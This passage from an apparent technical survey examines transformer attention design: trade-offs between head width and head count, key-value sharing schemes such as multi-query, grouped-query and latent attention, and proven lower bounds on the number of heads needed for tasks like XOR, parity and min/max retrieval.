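Adding a second layer can compensate for the poor selection of narrow heads, at least when there are only two points. A random head of dimension 1 selects the nearer point with a probability only about 1 / √D above one half. Suppose x₁ is nearer and 60 out of 100 such heads select it. A single layer that averages their outputs gives a blend of 60 percent x₁ and 40 percent x₂. A second layer can determine which point most heads selected and output x₁ alone.

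Amsel and colleagues prove that two layers of one-dimensional heads are enough if each layer has at least a constant times D³ / ε² heads. This is still many heads, but the number no longer grows exponentially. The construction gives each point two extra dimensions, which hold a label and serve as scratch space for the counting. They expect longer lists of points to require larger networks, and they conjecture that no narrow-headed transformer of fixed size can handle lists of every length. If the conjecture is false, depth can fully compensate for narrow heads on this task.

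They also trained ordinary multi-layer transformers on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. Each point had to find the farthest other point, because the nearest would have been itself. With one layer, a single head of dimension 64 learned the task, while 128 heads of dimension 32 failed. Extra layers helped the narrow heads, but the best narrow model, with five layers of 128 heads each, did no better than one layer with one full-width head. (This comparison leaves out the five-layer models with the standard number of parameters, which seemed to have trouble training.)

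In the 2024 version, the product of the query and key matrices in the trained one-layer models was almost exactly a large negative multiple of the identity matrix. This matches the theoretical solution, with the sign reversed to find the farthest point. In two-layer models, narrow heads also became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-width heads stayed accurate, which fits the conjecture but does not prove it.

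### Clear matches need little width

The nearest-neighbour task is hard for narrow heads because the candidates are nearly tied. Two random points in D dimensions typically have dot products with the reader that differ by about √2 / √D, or 0.02 when D is 4,096. A random projection to 64 dimensions changes each dot product by about 1 / √64, or 0.125, which is several times larger than that difference.

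A head that only needs to find one clear match can be much narrower. In a construction by Adler, each token's key is a random signature of d entries, each +1 or −1, and a token's query is the signature of the token it needs to read. The query's dot product is d with the right key and around √d in size with the others. With d = 64, the usual division by √d turns these into 8 and about 1. Among 1,000 tokens, the right one gets about 64 percent of the weight, or 99.9 percent if the queries are twice as long. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

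In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021), Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller prove a more general result for sparse patterns, in which each token attends to at most k others and at most k others attend to it. A head with fixed matrices can approximate any such pattern, with or without a causal mask, if d grows in proportion to k² times the logarithm of the text's length. This is consistent with Radon's theorem because the head only has to select small groups, and the proof uses token vectors chosen to suit the pattern. In a real model, earlier layers would have to produce those vectors.

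The constants are also large. Suppose each reader needs one token, and every other token should get less than a tenth of that token's weight. The formula then requires about 4,750 dimensions for a text of 1,000 tokens, more dimensions than tokens, and about 9,350 for a million. So the theorem shows that the required width grows slowly with text length, but not that 64 or 128 dimensions are enough.

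Language is probably closer to the case of clear matches. Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bounds rely on data that look the same from every direction, and they leave open how to extend the bounds to text, which consists of discrete tokens. Yao and Wang argue in *Thin Keys, Full Values* (2026) that a head can distinguish N categories of token using a number of dimensions proportional to log N, but needs far more to transfer their content. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) proves that under softmax, widening heads brings diminishing returns, particularly on long texts. This result is nearly the opposite of the proposal to match the head dimension to the text's length.

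Methods for speeding up trained models also select tokens using fewer dimensions than the heads have. *SALS* (2025) finds the important tokens by comparing only the leading coordinates of compressed queries and keys. Accuracy depends on which dimensions are used. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026) compares two earlier methods, one that keeps some of the original dimensions and one that keeps the directions that best reconstruct the keys. Keeping original dimensions was more accurate at every size tested, especially the smallest. These methods use the low-dimensional scores only to shortlist tokens, then compute attention over the shortlist, so they show that a few dimensions are enough for a rough selection but not that they are enough for the final weights.

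Other tasks do need wide selection. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a regression problem. Each prompt pairs a series of vectors with numbers computed from them by a hidden linear rule, and the model must infer the rule and apply it to a new vector. Six-layer models with eight heads failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input vectors' dimension. At a model width of 512, one full-width head learned the task, but eight standard heads did not.

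But the same work widened the selection without reducing the number of heads. Kuang and colleagues replaced the product of W_Q and W_K with a structured matrix that has full rank but few parameters. At a model width of 256, an unrestricted matrix has 65,536 parameters per head, a standard head of dimension 32 uses 16,384 for its scores, and the smallest structured matrix uses 8,192. Eight heads with this kind of scoring learned the task at a model width of 256, half the width that the single standard head needed.

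So narrow scoring caused the problem on this task, and having eight heads did no harm. On some other tasks, a single head falls short however wide it is, as Tesfaye and colleagues show in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (2026). Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck, and they expect high-rank scoring to help mainly with data that have many independent dimensions, such as scientific measurements.

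## The case for sharing keys and values between heads

Several heads can use the same keys and values and still differ in their queries and in what they write to the residual stream. The arguments for many heads and for wide heads both assume that every head stores its own keys and values. Because the KV cache doesn't store queries, a layer whose heads share keys and values can have many query heads and still keep a small cache.

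Three designs put this view into practice. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its DeepSeek-V2 model (2024). This design stores one compressed vector per token, and every head builds its own keys and values from that vector.

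### Sharing whole KV heads

Suppose a layer has H query heads but only G KV heads. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the sharing with a function g that assigns query head h to KV head g(h). The score that head h gives to token j, and the vector it sends from token j, are then

s_ij^h = q_i^h · k_j^g(h) / √d

u_j^h = v_j^g(h) W_O^h

Ordinary multi-head attention has as many KV heads as query heads (G = H), and multi-query attention has only one (G = 1). Grouped-query attention covers the values in between. With 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, for example, query heads 1 to 4 share the first KV head, heads 5 to 8 share the second, and so on. Shazeer's code switches to multi-query attention by deleting the letter that indexes heads from the keys, the values and their projection matrices, while keeping it in the queries and the output matrix.

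A layer stores 2Gd numbers per token. The table lists this count for 32 query heads of dimension 128, and includes latent attention, explained later in this section. The last column shows how many separate value numbers all heads together can read from one token.

| Scheme | Formula | Stored numbers per token | Value numbers for all heads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 2Hd | 8,192 | 4,096 |
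| Grouped-query, 8 KV heads | 2Gd | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Multi-query | 2d | 256 | 128 |
| Latent | 4d + d/2 | 576 | 512 |

### What sharing does to value updates

Under multi-query attention, every head reads the same d numbers, v_j, from token j, but each head multiplies them by its own slice of the output matrix. The resulting vectors v_j W_O^1 to v_j W_O^H can all point in different directions, so one token can still send updates in up to H directions, as many as with separate values. In the example above, that limit is 32 for all four schemes.

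The "Maria" example works with a shared value. The value of "Maria" is again (1, 1), for "singular" and "female". The first head's output slice keeps only the first number and the second head's keeps only the second, so the heads send (1, 0) and (0, 1), as they did with separate values. The heads can also share a key, because two opposite queries can give "Maria" a high weight in one head and a low weight in the other.

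Sharing values limits how the updates can vary from one source token to the next. Suppose the shared value has only one number, which records whether the subject is singular. Two heads can still write that number in two directions, but if one of those directions is reserved for gender, the pronoun would receive "Tom" marked as female, just like "Maria", because both are singular. In a layer with model width 4,096, 32 separate heads of dimension 128 can together read every dimension of a token's vector. Under multi-query attention they can read only 128 dimensions, or about three percent. This may be enough for many features of the kind that Yao and colleagues traced in Pythia-1b, where grammatical number took up a single direction. Other layers can also read other dimensions.

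Heads that share values also gain less from attending to the same tokens. If two heads with separate values have identical attention weights, they act as one head of dimension 2d, because their OV maps add up to a map of rank up to 2d. If they share a value, their sum is

a_ij v_j (W_O^1 + W_O^2)

which a single head of dimension d could have produced. The second head contributes something new only where its attention weights differ.

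Sharing keys also limits which groups of tokens a layer's heads can select. In a long enough text, every head has some groups it cannot select. These groups differ between heads with their own keys, but are the same for every query head in a layer with a shared key.

### Latent attention: separate values from one compressed vector

Latent attention stores a vector c_j of d_c numbers for each token and expands it differently for each head:

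c_j = x_j W_C

k_j^h = c_j W_UK^h and v_j^h = c_j W_UV^h

W_C has D rows and d_c columns, and each head's W_UK and W_UV have d_c rows and d columns. DeepSeek's version also rescales c_j to a standard size. The vector that head h sends from token j is c_j W_UV^h W_O^h. With d_c = 512 and d = 128, each head computes its own 128 combinations of the same 512 numbers. Under grouped-query attention with four KV heads, the layer also has 512 value numbers, but each head can use only the 128 in its group.

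During generation the program never has to build the separate keys. The product of a query with a key is

q_i^h · k_j^h = (q_i^h (W_UK^h)ᵀ) · c_j

so it multiplies the query by (W_UK^h)ᵀ once and compares the result directly with each stored c_j. Likewise it averages the stored vectors first and applies W_UV^h to the average. Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *TransMLA*, point out that the computation then looks like multi-query attention with one very wide shared head. But each query still passes through only 128 numbers before the program expands it to 512, so the head's scores don't gain the rank of a 512-dimensional head.

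Many current models, however, mark position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position. A rotation between the query and W_UK would prevent the program from merging them, so latent attention keeps a small separate key for position, which all heads share. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows DeepSeek-V3 in setting d_c to 4d and the size of the position key to d/2. At d = 128, this makes 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token regardless of the number of query heads, slightly more than two ordinary KV heads would need.

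Meng and colleagues prove that latent attention can represent any grouped-query layer with the same cache size. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads of dimension 128 in each layer. Each KV head serves seven query heads, so the program in effect copies each key seven times. Copying the columns of the key matrix instead gives the same keys. The enlarged matrix has 3,584 columns, but its rank is still at most 4 × 128 = 512, so it factors into one matrix that compresses a token to 512 numbers and another that expands them into 28 keys. The value matrix factors the same way, and the cache stays at 1,024 numbers per token in each layer.

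The reverse does not hold, because the heads in a group must use identical keys and values. If the 28 heads expand the 512 numbers in 28 different ways, no grouped-query layer with the same cache size can match them. The proof leaves out the rotations for position and the separate position key.

Greater expressive power does not guarantee a better trained model. Meng and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 models in this way and then trained only the key and value matrices on instruction data. The converted models reached a lower training loss and higher accuracy, especially in maths and code. But when they added the same expansion without initialising it from the factorisation, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 82.11 percent, against 81.96 percent for the unconverted model. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on where training starts, rather than on the added expressive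 power alone.

### The original comparisons

Shazeer tested multi-query attention on English-to-German translation and on a billion-word language-modelling benchmark. The language models had six layers, the translation models had six in the encoder and six in the decoder, and all had a width of 1,024. Shazeer added any parameters saved in attention to the feed-forward layers, so that every translation model had 211 million parameters and every language model 192 million. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher scores are better.

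| Query heads × dimension | Keys and values | Stored numbers per token | Translation loss | BLEU | Billion-word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 128 | Separate | 2,048 | 1.424 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| 8 × 128 | One shared set | 256 | 1.439 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| 1 × 128 | Separate | 256 | 1.518 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| 2 × 64 | Separate | 256 | 1.480 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| 4 × 32 | Separate | 256 | 1.488 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
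| 8 × 16 | Separate | 256 | 1.513 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the most direct evidence for the third view. Both models store one key and one value of 128 numbers per token. The multi-query model has seven more query heads, each with its own output slice, and offsets them with narrower feed-forward layers. The extra heads close 84 percent of the gap in translation loss between a single head and eight full heads, and 77 percent of the gap in billion-word perplexity. Most of the benefit of eight heads in these models therefore came from having eight queries and eight output slices rather than eight sets of keys and values.

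Multi-query attention also beat every alternative that used fewer or narrower heads to shrink the cache to the same size, and it cut decoding time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. But the models were very small by current standards, and the translation sequences had only 256 tokens.

Ainslie and colleagues instead started from a trained model, Google's large encoder-decoder T5-XXL. They averaged the key and value matrices of the heads in each group, then continued training for 5 percent of the original compute. Averaged over several summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks, the original model scored 47.2, the multi-query version 46.6 and the version with eight KV heads 47.1, so using eight KV heads recovered nearly all of the loss from sharing. They also found that multi-query training could be unstable. They tested only encoder-decoder models and did not train a large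 grouped-query model from scratch for comparison.

### Recent comparisons in language models

Liu and colleagues trained models of 2.9 billion parameters from scratch on 98.3 billion tokens of educational web text, adjusting the feed-forward layers to equalise the parameter counts. Each model had 24 layers, a width of 3,072 and 24 query heads. Perplexity in the table is an average over seven text collections. The two perplexity columns differ in whether the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers started at zero or at small random values.

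| Scheme | Stored numbers per token | Perplexity, zero start | Perplexity, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 6,144 | 13.860 | 14.094 |
| Grouped-query, 6 KV heads | 1,536 | 14.139 | 14.164 |
| Multi-query | 256 | 14.306 | 14.283 |
| Latent | 576 | 13.727 | 13.927 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the penalty for sharing differs in size. Grouped-query attention is 0.28 behind multi-head attention with one starting point and only 0.07 behind with the other. The penalty also depends on the text. In the zero-start models, grouped-query attention was level with multi-head attention on the collection it was trained on (9.427 against 9.434) and fell behind mainly on other text, such as the Pile, a mixed collection, where it scored 13.758 against 12.929.

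Latent attention beat full multi-head attention with less than a tenth of the cache. The experiment doesn't show that compression itself helps, because the models also differ in two other ways. A latent head compares 192 numbers when it scores a token, 128 for content and 64 for position, while the other heads in the table compare 128. The latent model also has wider feed-forward layers than the multi-head model.

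Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different ranking in *Virtual Head Attention*. They trained models of four sizes on 50 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Latent attention came last at every size. At 1.7 billion parameters it scored 52.49 percent, against 53.24 for multi-head and 54.09 for grouped-query attention. In a separate comparison, with 30 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens and a different set of benchmarks, latent attention scored higher than grouped-query attention with four KV heads, at 49.66 against 47.76.

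Ding and colleagues suggest that latent attention performs worse on a short training run. This would fit both their own reversal and the result of Liu and colleagues, who trained for about twice as many tokens as the smaller runs. But the head counts also varied. At 1.7 billion parameters, the latent and multi-head models had 12 heads, while the grouped-query model had 16 query heads.

Part of the case for sharing is that, with total parameters held roughly equal, a layer can use the weights it saves on keys and values for more query heads. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, grouped-query attention had between a third and 60 percent more query heads than multi-head attention and scored higher at all four smaller model sizes. Most of the leads were only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and repeated runs of the smallest grouped-query model varied by about that much, but the 0.85-point lead at 1.7 billion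 parameters is more convincing.

How far sharing can go is less settled. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 16 query heads, cutting the KV heads from eight to two lowered average accuracy from 54.09 to 53.09 percent. *Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (2024) proposes keeping a single KV head but making it wider and adding query heads. Ding and colleagues found that a version with 19 query heads scored 54.06, almost the same as grouped-query attention with eight KV heads, while storing a quarter as much, but it needed about 50 percent more training compute. Liu and colleagues tested the same design with the query heads' dimension doubled but kept their number at 24. Its perplexity was 14.315, no better than that of plain multi-query attention.

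A layer can also share numbers between keys and values. In *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) reuse part of each value vector as part of the key and add a small position key common to all heads. With 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and a position key of 64, the layer stores 8 × 128 + 64 = 1,088 numbers per token instead of 2,048. They report the same quality as grouped-query attention, and Liu and colleagues measured a slightly better perplexity (13.972 against 14.139).

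### Doubling the query heads without enlarging the cache

Once heads share keys and values, a designer can add query heads without enlarging the cache. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps, because their own design runs several attention computations per head and they wanted to know whether the larger number of computations could explain its good results. In three of their 2.9-billion-parameter models, they increased the query heads from 24 to 48 while keeping the head dimension at 128 and the cache unchanged. They narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the total number of parameters constant.

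One of the three models used grouped latent attention, a design by Zadouri and colleagues that splits the compressed vector in half and gives each part to half of the heads.

| Scheme | Feed-forward width, 24 → 48 heads | Perplexity, 24 heads | Perplexity, 48 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query, 6 KV heads | 9,728 → 7,680 | 14.139 | 14.213 |
| Latent | 9,448 → 7,320 | 13.727 | 13.836 |
| Grouped latent | 10,048 → 8,344 | 13.779 | 13.851 |

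Perplexity was 0.5 to 0.8 percent worse for all three models. The latent model was worse on all seven text collections, while the grouped latent model improved on three of them. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues give only one result per model, so it is safer to read these results as showing no improvement than as showing harm.

The heads kept their width in this comparison, so H × d rose from 3,072 to 6,144 instead of staying fixed. Neither narrow heads nor a shortage of compute can therefore explain the result, since 48 heads also make twice as many query-key comparisons as 24. Each token could send updates in 48 directions per layer instead of 24, but this helped the model no more than the 17 to 23 percent of feed-forward width it replaced.

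The result is evidence against taking parameters from the feed-forward layers to add query heads beyond 24 at this size. It does not show whether 48 heads would help if the feed-forward layers kept their width. Cutting the number of query heads can also lower accuracy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models of Ding and colleagues, going from 16 query heads to 8 while keeping two KV heads lowered accuracy by a further 0.71 points.

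## How many heads a task provably needs

A trained model with few heads may do badly because it has too few heads or because training missed a good solution. A proof that no setting of the weights works rules out the second explanation. Such proofs exist for several small tasks, and the simplest concerns one head and two bits.

### One head cannot compute XOR

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In Viswanathan (2026), *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, the input is two bits followed by an equals sign. A single head attends from the equals sign to the bits. A linear readout then has to produce the XOR by comparing a weighted sum of the head's output numbers with a threshold.

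Leave out positions and the equals sign's attention to itself for a moment. Let v_0 and v_1 be the value vectors of the two bits, and α_0 and α_1 the exponentials of their scores. The head outputs v_0 for the input (0,0) and v_1 for (1,1). For (0,1) and (1,0) it outputs

(α_0 v_0 + α_1 v_1) / (α_0 + α_1)

This is a weighted average, so it lies on the line segment between v_0 and v_1. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level, so its value in between can't be higher than at both ends or lower than at both ends. XOR requires one of these, depending on the choice of sign. A wider head doesn't help, because the segment is straight in any number of dimensions.

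If keys and values also depend on position, (0,1) and (1,0) can give different outputs. But each bit still adds a separate term to the numerator and denominator of the fraction, so the numerators for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as those for (0,1) and (1,0). The same holds for the denominators. The segment joining the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) therefore meets the segment joining the other two, and no linear readout can separate the two pairs.

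Two heads are enough. Both have a value of 1 for a 1-bit and 0 for a 0-bit. The first head gives a 1-bit nine times the weight of a 0-bit, and the second does the reverse.

| Bits | First head | Second head | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first head computes OR and the second computes AND. Their difference, with a threshold of 0.4, is XOR.

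As Viswanathan points out, one head would be enough if a feed-forward layer followed the attention layer. A head with equal weights outputs z = 0, 0.5 or 1 for zero, one or two ones, and z − 2 max(0, z − 0.5) is then 0, 0.5 or 0. The neuron that computes max(0, z − 0.5) replaces the second head, much as a neuron could filter out the unwanted feature in the "Maria" example.

### Longer strings of bits

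The XOR of a longer string, also called its parity, is 1 if the number of ones is odd. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that k heads with a linear readout can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, no matter how wide the heads are or how precise the arithmetic is.

The proof extends the one for XOR. With k heads, the score that determines the answer is a sum of k fractions. Multiplying it by all k denominators, which are positive, leaves its sign unchanged. Expanding the result gives a sum of terms. Each term is a product of k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so if there are k + 1 bits, no term depends on all of them.

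We can add up the expanded score over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd. Flipping the bit that a term ignores reverses the sign but doesn't change the term, so each term's contributions cancel in pairs and the total is zero. But if the layer computed parity correctly, every input's contribution would have the same sign, so the total could not be zero.

For the matching construction, let c be the number of ones. Rajaraman and colleagues choose the scores so that head j has the denominator c + j, and the values so that the sum of the k fractions changes sign whenever c increases by one. With three bits and three heads, the sums for zero, one, two and three ones are about 0.313, −0.016, 0.006 and −0.016.

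The required precision grows very fast. With 100 bits, 50 of them ones, terms larger than 10^70 in the same formula cancel to leave about 3 × 10^−72. No real model calculates with close to that precision, so the construction shows what is possible in principle, not what training could find.

A more powerful readout can make up for missing heads. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, let the readout be the sign of a polynomial in the layer's outputs and proved that n-bit XOR requires

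polynomial degree × number of heads ≥ n

On strings of bits, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions. Putting H heads over a common denominator gives polynomials of degree at most H, and a readout of degree g raises the maximum degree to gH. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a polynomial whose sign matches n-bit parity must have degree at least n.

For 100 bits, the bound allows, for example, 100 heads with a linear readout, ten heads with a readout of degree 10, or one head with a readout of degree 100. Hsu and Xu give constructions that reach the bound in every case. With a linear readout, each head's queries, keys and values can be single numbers, so 100 heads of dimension 1 are enough, while 99 heads of any width are not. In the nearest-neighbour task, by contrast, one full-width head outperforms a huge number of narrow ones.

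Parity needs so many heads because the answer changes with every additional 1 in the string. Hsu and Xu's result covers every yes-or-no question that depends only on the number of 1s. With a linear readout, such a question needs one head for each time its answer changes as the number of 1s increases from 0 to n (or one head if the answer never changes). "Are most of the bits 1s?" needs one head and "Are exactly half of the bits 1s?" needs two, however long the string is.

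In a real transformer, a feed-forward layer follows the attention layer, and its neurons do not compute polynomials. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, allows ratios of polynomials as readouts and uses them to approximate a feed-forward network. The resulting bound depends on how clearly the network separates the two answers. Earlier in 2026, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network of fixed size cannot compute parity once the string is long enough. If the feed-forward network may grow with the string, one head is enough, because the head can compute the fraction of ones and the neurons can compute parity from that fraction.

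### Most functions need far more heads than parity

Parity needs far fewer heads than most yes-or-no functions of n bits. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that 2^n heads are enough for any such function and that nearly all of them need at least a constant times 2^n / n². For 20 bits, this lower bound is about 2,600 heads if we take the constant to be 1, compared with 20 for parity.

The lower bound comes from counting functions. The answers of a k-head layer depend on only about 4kn numbers, regardless of its width, so k heads can produce at most 2^(constant × kn²) different functions. There are 2^(2^n) functions, so some of them need at least a constant times 2^n/n² heads. The argument doesn't identify a particular function that needs this many, and Rajaraman and colleagues list finding a natural example as an open problem.

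They also proved that a model width of 2k + 1 is enough for any yes-or-no task that a layer with k heads and a linear readout can compute at a larger width. For a single head, this is a width of three.

One of their lower bounds concerns a task somewhat closer to language. A hop goes from the last token to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the token after that. Models use the same step to continue a phrase that has already appeared in a text. A single layer needs at least m heads to make m hops. The known solutions use a number of heads that grows exponentially with m, so the true requirement could be much higher than m.

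### Finding the smallest and the largest number

One head can easily find either the smallest or the largest number in a list. Hsu and Xu studied whether a single head can encode both in the same output vector, so that one linear classifier can extract the minimum and another the maximum.

The list has n whole numbers between 1 and M. Let d be the length of the value vectors as lists of numbers, p the number of binary digits after the point in each entry, and ℓ an upper limit on the vectors' geometric length (their norm). Hsu and Xu proved that one head can succeed only if

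d(1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min{⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1) / 2⌋}

The left side is roughly the number of bits needed to store one value vector. For M = 100,000,001 and n = 20,003, both expressions on the right equal 10,001, so a single head with d = 128 would need about 78 bits per entry.

With one head per task, each head needs only 148 value dimensions with entries of +1 or −1. Then p = 0 and ℓ = √148, so the left side is about 681 for each head.

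In the head for the minimum, the number x has a score of about −25x, so the smallest number in the list gets nearly all the weight. Each number's value vector is a signature that differs from every other signature in at least a quarter of its entries. The classifier picks the number whose signature best matches the output. The head for the maximum uses the same signatures but reverses the sign of the scores.

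The comparison favours two heads less than it appears to, because the theorem counts only the precision of the values. The scores in this construction also need precision, since they go down to about −2.5 billion and the softmax has to distinguish steps of 25 among them.

#### Why one head fails

A single head gives each number one attention score and must use the same scores for both tasks. The 1935 Erdős–Szekeres theorem on sequences guarantees that among M numbers there are about √M whose scores either never fall or never rise as the numbers get larger.

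Suppose the weights never fall as the numbers increase, and take a list with one 3 and 20,002 sevens. The 3 gets at most 1/20,003 of the attention, but the classifier must still identify it as the minimum. The value vector of 3 must therefore differ greatly from that of 7 in some direction. The same holds for every number in the sequence compared with all the larger ones. If the weights never rise, the maximum causes the same problem in reverse.

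If each vector had a direction in which all later vectors were exactly zero, the vectors would be linearly independent, and 10,001 of them would need 10,001 dimensions. The directions only have to separate the vectors approximately, so somewhat fewer dimensions can be enough, but then the entries need more bits. Hsu and Xu bound this tradeoff by comparing the volumes the vectors span.

Hsu and Xu's head fails because it has to average the values with a single set of weights, even though they put no limit on queries or keys. This obstacle differs from the one in Adler's capacity argument, which concerned interference between queries and keys.

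The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and Hsu and Xu do not know whether it extends to nonlinear ones in general. They have a simpler argument for readouts that cannot change too sharply. Changing one 7 to a 3 in a list of n 7s lowers the minimum from 7 to 3. But if 7 has at least as much weight as 3, the head's output moves by at most 1/n of the distance between their value vectors. If 3 has more weight, the same limit applies to changing one 3 to a 7 in a list of n 3s, which raises the maximum from 3 to 7. The readout must therefore become steeper in proportion to the length of the list, or the value vectors must move further apart.

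### Tasks that combine several features

The exponential bound that Yu and colleagues proved for the sum of the largest and smallest numbers is one case of a broader theorem. They define "generalized D-retrieval tasks", where D is the number of features the task combines. We write F for this number because D already stands for the model width. Each feature is the smallest value that some function takes over a set of at least a quarter of the positions, and the output is a smooth function of the F features. With enough features, such tasks can approximate any continuous function of the input.

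If the layer has F heads, each can track one feature, and a head dimension of 2 is enough. The number of parameters outside the attention layer then grows no faster than 1/ε^γ, where ε is the permitted error. The exponent γ depends on how hard the functions are to approximate, not on the length of the list, and in favourable cases it is 2.

With fewer than F heads, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as 1/ε^k, where

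k = (n/4 − H − F + 1) / ((d + 1)H + 1) − 1

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. When there are too few heads, at least one feature has no head that attends most strongly to the inputs that determine it. Yu and colleagues build more lists that differ only in that feature than the heads' outputs can keep apart. Two of these lists must then produce almost the same head outputs although their correct answers differ. The feed-forward layer has to magnify the difference, which takes many neurons if the weights are limited in size.

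The bound depends heavily on the head dimension. For a list of 1,000 items, two features and one head, the formula becomes 248 / (d + 2) − 1:

| Head dimension | Exponent k | Growth in parameters when the error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | about 2 × 10^18 times |
| 64 | about 2.8 | about 7 times |
| 128 | about 0.9 | about 2 times |

At a dimension of 64, a common size, the lower bound for one head is not much worse than the favourable upper bound for two. At that dimension, the exponent would return to 61 only if the list had about 16,400 items. For large layers, k is roughly n / (4Hd) − 1, so under a fixed budget the penalty for too few heads depends mainly on the total width, Hd, and the length of the list, n.

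The theorem also assumes that every weight has a size of at most 1 and that the feed-forward part has two layers. If that part has up to five layers, the exponent in the bound falls to k/4, which is about 15 instead of 61. Yu and colleagues note that enormous weights would remove the exponential growth, but they consider such weights unrealistic.

A single head that copies the whole list needs a dimension equal to the number of items times the size of each item, or 1,000 for a list of 1,000 single numbers. Each item then has its own block of coordinates, so the items stay separate when the head averages them with equal weights.

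#### Experiments with four features

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on a task with F = 4. Each item is a list of four random numbers. The model must compute four different weighted sums for every item, find the largest value of each sum across the items, and add the four results. The table shows the squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers, for one-layer models with a total head width of about 32.

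| Heads × head dimension | Error, 8 items | Error, 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 0.0175 | 0.0303 |
| 2 × 16 | 0.0072 | 0.0102 |
| 3 × 11 | 0.00021 | 0.00048 |
| 4 × 8 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000006 |
| 5 × 7 | 0.0000022 | 0.0000003 |

Going from three heads to four cut the error on long lists by a factor of more than 800, even though each head became narrower. Adding a fifth head changed the error much less. With three features, the sharp drop in error came at three heads. In two-layer models with four features, it came at two heads per layer, which fits the conjecture that the heads of all layers count together. These results are strong evidence for the theory on tasks built to match it.

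The results on real data are much weaker. In a text-retrieval task, a two-layer model had to pick the right passage for a query from up to 64 candidates. With 64 candidates, training accuracy rose from 15 percent with one head to 99 percent with 12. With about 12 or more heads, adding candidates hardly lowered training accuracy. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a transition near the number of features the task requires. But accuracy on new queries was 12.6 percent with one head, 13.7 percent with two and 9.0 percent with 12.

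Each head kept a dimension of 32 in this experiment, so models with more heads also had more parameters. The extra heads seem to have helped the model memorise its training queries. Accuracy close to 100 percent also means that the length of the list can make little difference, whatever the number of features.

An image-classification experiment has the same weakness. With the shortest inputs, training accuracy reached 98 percent with 10 heads, where Yu and colleagues place the transition. Accuracy on new images stayed near 70 percent with 8 to 16 heads and fell to 65 percent with 24.

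### One layer and one reading token

All these proofs concern a single attention layer with the answer read from one token. Reading it from a different token can remove the need for a second head. In the task that Tesfaye and colleagues used to separate one head from two, the input is two symbols plus a selector and a final query token, and the model must output the first or second symbol depending on the selector. One head of any width fails if a linear readout takes the answer from the final token. Hsu and Xu note that this impossibility no longer holds if the answer may come from the selector token. The selector's own query can then direct attention to the correct symbol.

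The XOR proof has the same gap. Let the second bit be the reading token, so that it attends to the first bit and to itself. Give the first bit a value of 1 if it is a 1 and 0 otherwise, and give the second bit twice its own value. If the first bit is a 1, it gets 0.9 of the attention, and if it is a 0, it gets 0.1. A linear readout can also use the second bit directly, because it is already in that token's residual stream. Subtracting it from the head's output gives:

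| First bit, second bit | Head output | Output minus second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 now gives XOR with one head and no feed-forward layer. The proof does not apply here because it assumes the reading token's own vector is the same for every input. In a language model, nearly every token attends to other tokens, and a later layer can copy a result from the token where it was computed to the token where it is used.

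The theorems concern only how much one reading token can collect from many source tokens. They therefore also leave out the main argument for many heads, which is that one source token can send different content to different reading tokens.

Much less is known about models with several layers. Chiang and Cholak showed earlier that extra depth and feed-forward layers can overcome the limits on parity, so a lower bound for one layer does not carry over to a deep model. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether some explicit function needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a modest number per layer in a network a few layers deep.

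## Experiments that trade head count against head width

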